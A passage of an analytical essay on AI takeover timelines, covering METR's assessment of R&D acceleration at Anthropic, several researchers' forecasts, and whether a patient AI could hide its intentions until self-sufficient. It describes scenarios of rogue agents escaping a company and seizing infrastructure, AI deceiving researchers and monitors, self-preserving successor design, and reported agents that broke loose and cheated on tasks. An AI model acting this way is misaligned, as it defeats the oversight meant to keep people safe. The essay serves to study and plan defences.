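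Lee and Cotra count from the present, whereas Kokotajlo and Patel counted from the arrival of superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence to take decades to arrive could accept both Kokotajlo's one-year figure and Lee's view that self-sufficiency is unlikely within 20 years.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the striking new evidence from 2026 concerns the ability clock. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

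This estimate is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

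METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, half of the current pace is additional, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that half, or 40 per cent of the total. This crude estimate puts Anthropic not far short of Bostrom's crossover, and it leaves out AI's contribution to the earlier pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance doesn't yet seem to be rising fast enough to cancel out the extra effort.

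Faster progress makes institutions slower relative to the models, even if the institutions don't change. If models improve at twice the old pace, then in the 18 months a legislature spends on a bill, they advance as far as they used to in three years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about an even faster transition, in which people would have no time for long deliberation or for learning by trial and error.

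Public information about the pace of progress also arrives late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, almost four months later. In that time, models improving at double speed would have made nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

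Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the next year's worth of progress at the old pace takes six months, the following year's worth three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. The total never exceeds 12 months, however many steps it includes:

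6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Real progress would run into some limit before then. The important question is whether it would do so before or after superintelligence.

Patel has become much more worried about this. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

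Patel's main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. Toby Ord objects that AI proves theorems well but has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or discover new fields. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants a recipe that measurably improves its models. An AI can make a lot of progress by patiently trying combinations of existing ideas.

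This seems like a good argument about AI research, but it doesn't carry over easily to factories. A computer can often check a proof or a training method quickly, whereas an engineer who wants to know whether a robot's elbow will last three years may have to run it for months. Patel's change of mind therefore brings forward the start of the industrial build-up, but doesn't by itself shorten the 12 years or so he allowed for it in April 2025. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and the factories still needed that long, AI would become self-sufficient in about 2042.

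In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI systems could make ten years of progress in six months with a fixed supply of computing power. In the same conversation, Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

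Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. In April 2025 he told Patel that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does in about 2045. He and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu reasoned that AI had gained one major ability roughly every three years, with about a thousandfold increase in computing power each time, and that only three or four more tenfold increases were feasible. Erdil thought AI was still very far from being able to pick up an unfamiliar video game and play it. In November 2026 he expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by 2027. His two median dates are five years apart but aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one is for full automation, which may include physical work. If it does, the newer estimate covers the industrial clock as well as the ability clock, and his forecast has shortened by more than five years on a like-for-like basis.

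Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the gap between their probabilities does not greatly affect what governments should do. This seems right for preparing a response. Even a 20 per cent chance of a very short takeoff justifies rehearsing a shutdown, because a rehearsal is a small burden compared with the damage it might prevent.

Christiano's forecast is one of the few that also address the timing of the takeover itself. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, and he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he says the risk of a takeover in the next year looks more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also thinks risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice that things are going wrong and respond properly.

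In the scenario that worries Christiano, as summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a group of rogue agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the American government. All this might plausibly happen within six to 12 months. The AI would need few permits, though it would still depend on people to maintain its computers. Christiano's 10 per cent is a judgement, not the result of a model, but slow planning approval and slow chip plants are little reason to lower it.

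### Whether an AI could wait

Slow institutions are less of an obstacle to an AI that isn't in a hurry. It could behave well, apply for its permits and attack only when it no longer needed people. A 24-month permit process would postpone the takeover by at most 24 months. The delay might even help the AI by giving people more time to start trusting it, as it does in *AI 2027*.

In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Making your mental contents look innocuous while maintaining their semantic content*, the philosopher John Danaher accepts that a sufficiently "time-indifferent" AI could hide its intentions for a very long time. But he thinks this belief has serious drawbacks, since no amount of good behaviour could then rule out a future betrayal, and a dangerous AI might already exist.

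Danaher is right that good behaviour alone can't settle the matter, but people may have other evidence. The discussion raises a doubt about whether an AI could make its thoughts look innocent and still use them to plan. If researchers can read even some of a model's internal workings, a patient AI has to keep deceiving them, and a longer wait gives them more chances to catch it.

How much a longer wait helps people depends on how hard they look. Suppose, again as an illustration, that people have a fixed chance each month of exposing a hidden AI. The table shows its chance of staying hidden throughout three of the build-ups from the worked example:

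| Length of build-up | 1 per cent chance of exposure a month | 5 per cent chance of exposure a month |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 70 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 14.4 months | 87 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 4.8 months | 95 per cent | 78 per cent |

Keeping all the permits lowers the AI's chance of staying hidden only from 87 to 70 per cent with poor monitoring, but from 48 to 16 per cent with better monitoring. Permits and monitoring therefore work best together, so anyone who relies on slow planning offices to stop a patient AI should also want well-funded investigators.

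In practice, the monthly chance would change. It might rise as researchers developed better tools, or fall as the AI improved and officials gave it more of the monitoring work.

An AI might also have to act quickly, before its developer retires it or a rival overtakes it. If progress at every company doubled in speed, an AI's lead over its rivals would last about half as long. Faster progress therefore makes waiting riskier for the AI, though it also gives people less time to prepare.

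The AI might avoid retirement by designing its own successor, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. It would have much less influence over a rival company's model, though the two might make a deal. It would also have to be confident that its successor shared its goals, the same problem its human developers had failed to solve.

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face only about two months after agents began breaking loose inside the company, according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Several groups of agents formed and disappeared over the summer, and some of them investigated their own mortality. The attack shows that capable AI agents can act rashly, but it is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would plan a takeover, because agents that were cheating on tasks had little reason to plan years ahead.

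If rivals or investigators forced an AI to hurry, it would probably have to act before it was self-sufficient. The time needed to build up industry would then matter less, and the time needed to seize power would matter more. The AI would still need people and would be less ready than it would have been with more time, but people might have only days to respond. Permits could help force this early attempt by making the industrial route too slow, and the outcome would then depend on whether people had prepared their response.

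Slowing AI development would both hurt and help a patient AI. Under *AI 2040*'s Plan A, researchers would have ten more years to find a hidden AI. But the AI would also be under less pressure from better models, so it could wait longer. A slowdown would therefore protect people best if they used the extra years to examine the models they already had.
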